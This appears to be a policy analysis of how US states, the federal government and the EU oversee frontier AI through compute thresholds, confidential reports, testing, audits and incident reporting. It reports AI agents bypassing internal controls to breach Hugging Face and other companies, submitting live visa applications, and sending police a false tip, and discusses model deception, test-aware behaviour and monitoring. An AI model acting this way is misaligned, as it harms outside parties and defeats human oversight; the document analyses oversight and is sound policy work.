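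SB 53's duties to publish a framework and release reports apply only to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one such model, and its revenue then makes it a large one, but these duties still don't cover its models below the threshold. The company could therefore publish a full risk summary for a weaker model above the threshold and none for a stronger model trained more efficiently below it. SB 53's whistleblower protection is broader and covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

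Which models escape, then? Replying to backslashN, a commenter called Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's words are consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it, and possibly Opus 5. This is an outsider's guess, and it shows how little a government could establish without asking the company. Other gaps follow from the wording of the laws:

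- A developer can train a very large model and use its output to teach a smaller one. The definition doesn't mention the computing power that went into the teacher.
- A company that retrains somebody else's large open model probably isn't a frontier developer, because SB 53 looks for companies that used that much computing power themselves.
- A company whose models all stay below the line has no duties under these laws, even if one of them is the best in the world.

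The practical damage is probably small for now. Anthropic has been publishing system cards for its models whether or not a state requires it, and other large developers usually do the same. But they could stop, and the ban on misleading statements probably doesn't cover what a company says about the risks of a model below the threshold. A government would again be relying on developers' goodwill for information about some of the models it most wants to understand.

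The gap is also likely to grow. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same amount of computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today could then be matched with 10^26 in two years, and after that, equally capable models would start to fall below the laws' threshold. The laws might still cover the largest training runs, but they would miss companies just behind the frontier, whose models may be as dangerous as the ones that first worried legislators.

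### Other ways to draw the line

The easiest change would be to lower the threshold. The European Union applies the strictest part of its rules on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but fall below all three American ones. The states already excuse companies with revenue below $500 million from the demanding duties, so a lower threshold would mostly mean more paperwork for very large firms. This weakens the usual objection that lowering it burdens small companies. A lower threshold would still become outdated in the same way as the current one.

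Legislators have also tried using training cost as a threshold, as in the vetoed SB 1047. The Institute for Law & AI describes an early version of the RAISE Act that likewise set the threshold at $100 million. A cost test spares academics and small startups, but it loosens even faster than a compute test. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If new chips did twice the work for the same rent, the same model would cost $70 million and fall below the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't weaken a compute test in this way, though better algorithms weaken both tests. A company can also partly choose which salaries and failed experiments to count as part of a model's cost.

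Another possibility is to measure the model itself. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A law that relied on it could miss a model that learned its most dangerous skills in the later stages.

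Testing for dangerous abilities would come closest to what governments care about, but a company can't know the result until it has trained the model. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, when it advises on definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early on if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does well on the first two, because a company plans its training runs in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders would probably have misjudged whether some models were covered.

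New York will at least know which companies consider themselves covered. Large frontier developers will have to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. The office can also consider adding publication duties by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. That power doesn't clearly extend to changing the threshold, which is set by statute.

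California is less flexible. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. An agency that wrote the definition itself, as Winter and Bullock propose, could respond to Kaplan's disclosure within months. But companies would reasonably worry about a regulator that could extend its own reach, and a new administration could use the same power to narrow the definition until it covered no one.

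Legislators could avoid much of this argument with a modest change. They could keep the current tests for deciding which companies are large frontier developers, but require those companies to publish risk assessments for their most capable models regardless of how much computing power went into them. This would close the gap at Anthropic, though not at a company that never crosses the threshold. California may soon have a chance to consider it. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, and the department's first recommendations are due six weeks later.

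## What do confidential reports, government tests and audits add?

Developers leave some information out of published safety documents because criminals and rival companies can read them. They can put more into a confidential report to an agency, but the agency must trust the company's account unless someone else tests the model or inspects the company. The American government started with reports under President Biden and has moved to voluntary tests under President Trump. The European Union asks for reports and has legal powers to check them.

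### The first federal reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. The term meant powerful general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo on the powers that American officials already had over AI, sets out what section 4.2 of the order required companies to report:

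- how they were training such models, and how they protected the training;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- how the models performed in red-teaming.

Companies had to provide this "on an ongoing basis", so officials would hear about a model while the company was still building it.

A president can force private companies to hand over information only if Congress has already granted that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in the interests of national defence. The Commerce Department exercises this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had mostly used it to survey industries that matter to the military. The bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

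Some Republicans, libertarians and technology lobbyists objected that the Defense Production Act was about producing goods, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered these arguments legally dubious, but thought the open-ended duty to report was a bigger problem. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, and even those had critics, including President George H. W. Bush, who complained in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses. Biden's order ended before any court settled whether the Act authorized its reporting requirement. The Act is also a weak basis for permanent reporting because Congress renews it only for limited periods, such as six years in 2019.

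### The proposed rule of 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine. It would have worked in four steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would check whether it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It would also check whether it had acquired a computing cluster above a stated size.
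2. If the answer to either was yes, it would notify the bureau by email.
3. The bureau would send back questions about matters such as the company's safety tests and its physical and digital security.
4. The company would have 30 days to answer, and the bureau could then ask for clarification.

The six months' notice was probably the most valuable part. Officials would have known that a company was about to train an unusually large model, and could have used the time to prepare tests or find experts. No American law now in force gives them that much warning. The bureau could also have added questions as soon as officials became worried about something new, such as automated AI research, whereas a statute that lists what companies must report will miss whatever its drafters didn't think of.

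According to Winter and Bullock, OpenAI and Anthropic's comments suggested changes to what companies would have to report and how often. If Winter and Bullock are right that the rule amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months, these suggestions can't have been about the amount of work. Answering the bureau's questions would have taken more work than sending the emails, and the answers would have been much more sensitive.

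Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bureau never finalized the rule.

### What did officials actually receive?

Section 705 allows the government to demand information without issuing a rule. Commerce Department accounts on social media announced that companies had to submit reports, including safety test results, by January 29, 2024, more than seven months before the bureau proposed its rule. The bureau later mentioned a pilot survey it had carried out earlier in 2024. Winter and Bullock write that the government collected information about frontier models "pursuant to a proposed rule", but this can't be quite right, because a proposed rule doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

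The most likely explanation is that some companies answered at least one set of questions directly under the Act. The department had published no further details when LawAI wrote its memo. The public record still doesn't show which companies replied, what they revealed or whether any official acted differently as a result.

The episode supports a narrower part of Winter and Bullock's case, that governments can set up reporting quickly. Commerce apparently made its first demands three months after an order. But the episode can't show that confidential reporting improves decisions.

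### Reports to Brussels

The European Union's arrangement is more durable because its AI Act is a statute. The Code of Practice explains how a developer of the most powerful models can comply. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, much as the American states require, and gives the European AI Office an unredacted copy. It also writes a report on each model the chapter covers, and the office should normally have that report by the time the model goes on sale in Europe.

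In the model report, the company has to justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions it no longer would. The company also includes any outside evaluators' reports. None of the American state laws requires this kind of justification. An official who has this justification can question a particular step in it, for instance by asking why the company thinks its safeguards would stop a determined expert when only its own employees have tried to defeat them.

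European officials still don't see everything. Winter and Bullock note that developers must write these documents but do not always have to send them to the office. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Because a model report accompanies a release, a developer generally won't have to write one for a model it doesn't release.

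The AI Office has better means of checking what it receives than any American agency. The Act lets it demand further documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Officials may rarely need to use these powers, because a company that knows they can check its information has a good reason to be accurate the first time.

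### Reports to Sacramento

SB 53 gives California regular information, which Europe mostly lacks, about models that nobody outside a company can use. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and describes to the office in writing.

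Suppose the unreleased models that alarmed employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the companies assessed whether those models could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Under SB 53, California should then be receiving summaries of the results. The law doesn't ensure that federal officials, who have far more expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, receive them too.

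This channel has clear weaknesses. The company writes the summary, decides which assessments to make, and leaves out any model below the compute threshold. The law keeps the summaries confidential, so reading them falls to an office that mainly handles earthquakes, floods and fires. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally can't process detailed reports securely or make much use of them, and would rather have a federal agency collect them. They are probably right that the reports would do most good there. But companies currently have no federal duty to report, and California's summaries at least create a dated record of what a company told the state about its internal models. If something later goes wrong, investigators can compare that record with what the company's staff knew at the time.

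### Testing by agreement

Officials who have only a report can check it for contradictions with the company's previous report or its public system card. But they can't find a danger the company has missed unless someone outside the company uses the model.

American government testing began with voluntary agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later the White House was still pressing Meta to join, as Hale (2026) reported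 in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Most of the big developers had therefore agreed to testing, but because it was voluntary, a company with something to hide could have declined.

Britain's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. It has sometimes tested models jointly with its American counterpart, and the two have published some of the results, including a November 2024 report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases. There was little reason to keep this result secret because the jailbreaks were already public, and it gave other governments a reason not to rely too heavily on the safeguards.

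Winter and Bullock argue that America gains from exchanging test results with close allies even though it has most of the leading companies. Testing experts are scarce, and two teams are likely to try different tests. The exchange is worth less to the British and American publics when one country no longer publishes its assessments.

### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a new kind of review. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on whether a model scores above a certain level on classified tests of how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

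A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to strengthen their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from when the partners receive the model, though news reports often count them back from the later public release.

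Defining models by what they can do avoids much of the trouble with compute thresholds, because a developer can't escape the definition by training a dangerous model more efficiently. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that deceived its testers or gave expert advice on making a biological virus would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider move from AI safety, such as whether a model follows human values, towards security against attacks.

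Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

### GPT-5.6 and the limits of "voluntary"

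The government was already reviewing models before the framework the order called for was finished. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company to improve the models' security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

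OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 with a two-week restricted release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argues that this episode exposed basic gaps in the process. Nobody had defined when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. The government had approved about 100 organisations for access by August but had not published its criteria for choosing them. Official sources also don't show what the testers found in GPT-5.6, or whether their findings changed the release.

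De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they think resisting would leave them worse off. OpenAI's executives have very likely noticed what happened to Anthropic. Such pressure probably gets the government better access than a purely voluntary scheme would. But it also makes access depend on a company's relationship with the White House. A company out of favour may worry that the government will use whatever testing reveals about its model as a reason to shut it down.

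The Anthropic case also shows that officials have more power than was apparent when Winter and Bullock wrote in April. They can sometimes restrict a model even though no law requires a company to submit it for testing. LawAI had already listed export controls among the most promising of the government's existing powers. Export law can apply even within the United States, where showing a controlled item to a foreigner can count as an export. But it generally doesn't apply to software that a developer has published for anyone to use. The government therefore has much more power over closed models, which run on their developer's own computers, than over open ones, whose weights anybody can download.

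### What remains secret

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended meetings with officials and described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they said:

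- The framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials encouraged companies to share models that were close to release, rather than early versions.

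Testing a nearly finished model lets testers examine it with its safeguards in place, without wasting time on flaws that the developer was going to fix anyway. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it has a strong incentive to treat the government's findings as an obstacle to a launch. Officials also learn nothing this way about models that a company never plans to release. The Biden-era rule would have given them much earlier notice, but no chance to try the model themselves. A government could ask for both early notice and a chance to test the model before release.

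Some secrecy is also sensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn what the agency considers difficult. De Mooy accepts this and asks only for the kind of openness that export controls already have. For decades, the government has published the technical limits that trigger a review, such as the strength of an encryption system, while keeping its own methods classified. She also wants it to publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Publishing this information wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would let Congress find out whether the reviews achieve anything.

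The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to notice errors. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. This would take up some of a review period of only 30 days. The centres would also be less independent of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and pays for much of their work, than of the AI companies, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at giving the Pentagon unwelcome findings.

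### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

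This goes further than the June order in some respects. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies during training, usually before the government's review begins. But the auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the accord creates no legal duty to show them to the government. A better-informed board may well make better decisions, but officials could still know no more than before.

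Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises him on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord's text mentions that future laws or regulations might make the measures compulsory. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, did not sign it.

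The government has since taken a small step towards getting its own information. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of its leaders will build a system for companies to warn officials about breaches and other problems, and that two officials will run a working group on the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

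### What auditors can check

Unlike a test of a model, an audit examines the company that built it. Auditors can read internal records, interview staff and check whether a developer ran the tests it described. Winter and Bullock propose that auditors verify both that a company follows its safety policy and that the policy is good enough.

An auditor can check whether a company follows its policy much more easily than whether the policy is good enough. If the policy says two employees must approve any copying of the weights, the auditor can look at the logs. To judge the policy itself, the auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and no American law has settled that. Early audits will therefore probably concentrate on whether companies do what they promised, and a company with a weak policy could pass every year. Illinois will be the first of the three states to require annual audits,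 starting in 2028.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company has overlooked. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. But OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and a less confident company might not.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may also be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they follow detailed accounting standards, so another accountant can tell when they have been too lenient. AI auditing has few agreed standards so far.

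OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his order, proposes a partial solution. The government's AI testing centre would write standards for technical assessments and certify the organisations that carry them out. These assessors would periodically examine a developer's most capable internal models, its security and its progress towards automating AI research, and send their findings to the centre. OpenAI argues that tests triggered by a release may not show governments how capabilities develop over time. Of the current proposals, this one best addresses the problem of models that never leave the company.

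The same document calls for compulsory government testing of the most capable models before release, once the centre has enough staff. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Companies rarely ask for compulsory tests of their own products, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so. The proposal also suits the company quite well, because OpenAI would keep the final decision on every release and the new federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks. The deadline is the most debatable part. It stops a slow or hostile agency from holding up a model forever, but it would also let a Congress that wanted to weaken the tests underfund the centre and let the deadlines pass. De Mooy also favours release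 by default when time runs out, but would let the government hold a model back if it named a legal power for doing so and gave its reasons. That version seems better, as long as such a power exists.

### Which channel reveals what?

The table compares how the three channels could work with competent staff and clear legal powers. In almost every row, American officials currently have less than the table describes.

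| What officials want to know | Confidential reports | Government tests | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for large training runs | Can give months of notice | Reveal nothing, as there is no model yet | Can compare the plans with company records |
| Dangerous abilities of a model near release | Show the results of the company's own tests | Can find abilities the company missed, using classified knowledge; may still miss some | Can confirm that the company ran the tests it described |
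| Abilities of models kept in-house | Show what the company has assessed and the law requires it to send | Reveal nothing unless the company gives access | Can cover them if the auditor's contract does |
| Deception and evasion of human control | Show what the company noticed | Can find some, but a model may behave better when it detects a test | Can show whether the company's monitoring works |
| Security of model weights | Give the company's description | Reveal little | Can inspect the systems and logs |
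| Automation of AI research | Can supply figures on staff and computing power | Can measure a model's research skills, but not how the company uses them | Can check the company's figures |
| Whether a company keeps its safety promises | Give only the company's account | Reveal little | Can answer this best, if the auditor is independent |

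## When must a developer report that something has gone wrong?

A developer has to file an incident report when something goes wrong, whereas safety frameworks, quarterly summaries and audits follow a schedule. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

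No single US federal law covers AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American companies must disclose some of them under laws that Congress and the states wrote for other purposes. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if it finds no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. State AI laws and European rules fill only part of this gap.

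### The parts of an incident rule

An incident reporting rule has to specify which events count, how much harm they must cause, what starts the reporting period, how long it lasts, who receives the report and what happens afterwards. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective, as when a 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to an event because the definition leaves it out, or when a broad definition produces reports that nobody follows up.

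*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It adds other choices, such as whether people can report anonymously and how the authorities enforce the duty to report. Its working definition of an incident covers both near misses and events that caused real-world harm, but experts had not agreed on a definition as of July 2025.

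California's SB 53 has a much narrower one. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
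- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The injury requirement excludes many incidents. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to tell California until the theft had hurt someone, and by then a report could do little good. The duty also covers only models above the compute threshold, which excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. The state encourages developers to report incidents with other models but does not require it.

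The table compares California's rule with those of New York and the European Union. The Illinois law largely follows California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and harm | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Largely the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
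| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns of the incident | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

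Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for those that signed its safety chapter. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a company that signed would have five days to report a theft that it might never have to report in California.

The rules also differ in what a company must report and investigate. Under the European code, after its first report, the developer has to analyse the cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, the developer has to report the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the model was in internal use, but it doesn't have to find out why the incident happened. From 2027, California's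 Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage, so deception was the only one of California's four categories that might have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but California would also have had to decide whether they deceived the company in doing so, and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

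New York's law would probably have given the same result if it had been in force. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that meet the definition.

OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The breach fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well, and that category doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The European rule therefore worked better than California's in this case, though mainly in getting a notice to officials. As GovAI points out, the EU doesn't require an outsider to investigate an incident, nor does it require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

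Much of what happened next was voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and published its own incident report, and that two independent testing organisations published analyses. GovAI thinks the voluntary investigations of recent incidents identified concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the breach is evidence of deep flaws in both frontier companies' security and government oversight of those companies.

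OpenAI's disclosure also led a competitor to check its own tests. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, Common Dreams reported that month. Anthropic paused work in some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests. This may be the best evidence from 2026 that one company's incident report can make another company safer. If Anthropic had noticed its earliest break-in when it happened, in April, and warned its competitors, OpenAI might have checked its own controls months sooner.

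In a follow-up letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information they had asked for. They wanted a full timeline of the three incidents and the complete findings of METR, which Anthropic had asked to do an independent review. Anthropic had no legal duty to report any of this, so the members could do little more than ask again.

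### How long do incidents go unnoticed?

Anthropic's earliest break-in went undetected for about three months. In October the company disclosed more cases in which its models did things during testing that nobody had told them to do. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

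| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins | April | The public in late July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | The police in early October, after Anthropic detected it in late September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | The State Department on October 8, the public on October 9 |

*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the dates of the visa applications, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives those of the police tip. The Philadelphia police criticised what they called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

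Most of that delay came before the company knew about the tip. If SB 53 had covered the incident, the 15 days would have started in late September, when Anthropic found the tip. A report in early October would probably have been on time, even though the police had held false information all summer. Better monitoring could have cut the delay by months, far more than the days a shorter deadline would have saved.

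A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also discourages companies from looking for problems, because a developer that searches 141,000 test records may find something it has to report and can avoid that duty by never searching. Lawmakers could require developers to monitor their agents and review the records within a set time, or they could run the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the problem. The monitoring duty seems better because it is easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether a company reviewed last month's records, whereas a court would have to decide what a careful company would have noticed, in an industry where even the best monitoring is new.

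### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

In spring 2026, the federal government was still working out the basics of responding to AI incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to the country's existing plans for responding to cyber incidents. In May, two NIST officials gave a presentation on how to do this, *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). That month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which argues that managing frontier AI risks depends on getting timely, usable information to the right people.

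The visa applications made the subject urgent. On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement requiring AI companies to immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and to remedy the harm. The statement called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's summary of an Axios report. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

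A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, and Congress hadn't passed a law requiring these reports. The demand also left most parts of an incident rule unsettled. A company can't meet a deadline of "immediately" without knowing what counts as an incident. Still, a large developer would probably have been unwise to ignore the demand, since the same government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

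Officials then began to work out the details. On October 15, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, took charge of building the task force's reporting system. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents.

### Control incidents and near misses

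The three agencies' main contribution is a definition of a "control incident". In Hoefer's account, one occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, though one event can be both.

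The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directs the model, for instance by planting instructions in something it reads. The distinction is helpful because those cases require better defences against attackers, while a company whose model ignored its limits without being directed to may need to change how it trains the model.

A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed would probably qualify. The agencies provide channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

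The table applies these rules to the year's best-known cases, all of which happened before the agencies published their definition. The entries are judgements about how the rules would probably apply, except where they describe what officials and OpenAI did about Hugging Face.

| Case | California | European Union | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Below the threshold, according to state officials | OpenAI notified the authorities | Control incident |
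| Anthropic's models break into three companies | Probably below the threshold | Possibly serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably control incidents |
| A model submits 20 visa applications | Below the threshold | Probably not serious enough | Probably a control incident |
| A model sends police a false tip | Probably below the threshold | Probably not serious enough | Probably a control incident |

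No company has to follow the agencies' definition, which is the widest, and California's binding rule probably covers none of the four cases. Timing partly explains why California's rule is narrower. When California passed SB 53 in 2025, legislators could only guess that an AI incident would involve deaths, stolen weights or a deceptive model. The agencies wrote their definition after several AI agents had gotten into other people's computers.

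The federal definition's terms "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to the company's judgement, and a company with an embarrassing incident may decide that it doesn't qualify. A broad definition could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Anthropic's review found about one break-in for every 47,000 evaluations, which suggests that break-ins alone would produce few reports. Near misses are presumably more common, but nobody has published a comparable count. Developers could send full reports on serious near misses and regular totals for the rest.

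### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief came out four weeks before the federal practices. Hoefer cites it as part of a long line of research on learning from accidents and near misses. It proposes changes to the binding rules in the American states and the EU:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
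4. Make it possible to tell more reliably which agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposal to cover training, evaluation and internal use is probably the most urgent. Anthropic's three break-ins, the visa applications and the false tip all happened during testing, so a rule that applied only after a model's release would not have covered them. SB 53 does apply to internal use, so in California the greater problem is the harm threshold. Legislators could fix it with a small amendment that counts an agent's unauthorised access to outside systems as a critical safety incident, whether or not the access injures anyone. That amendment would have covered the Hugging Face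 breach.

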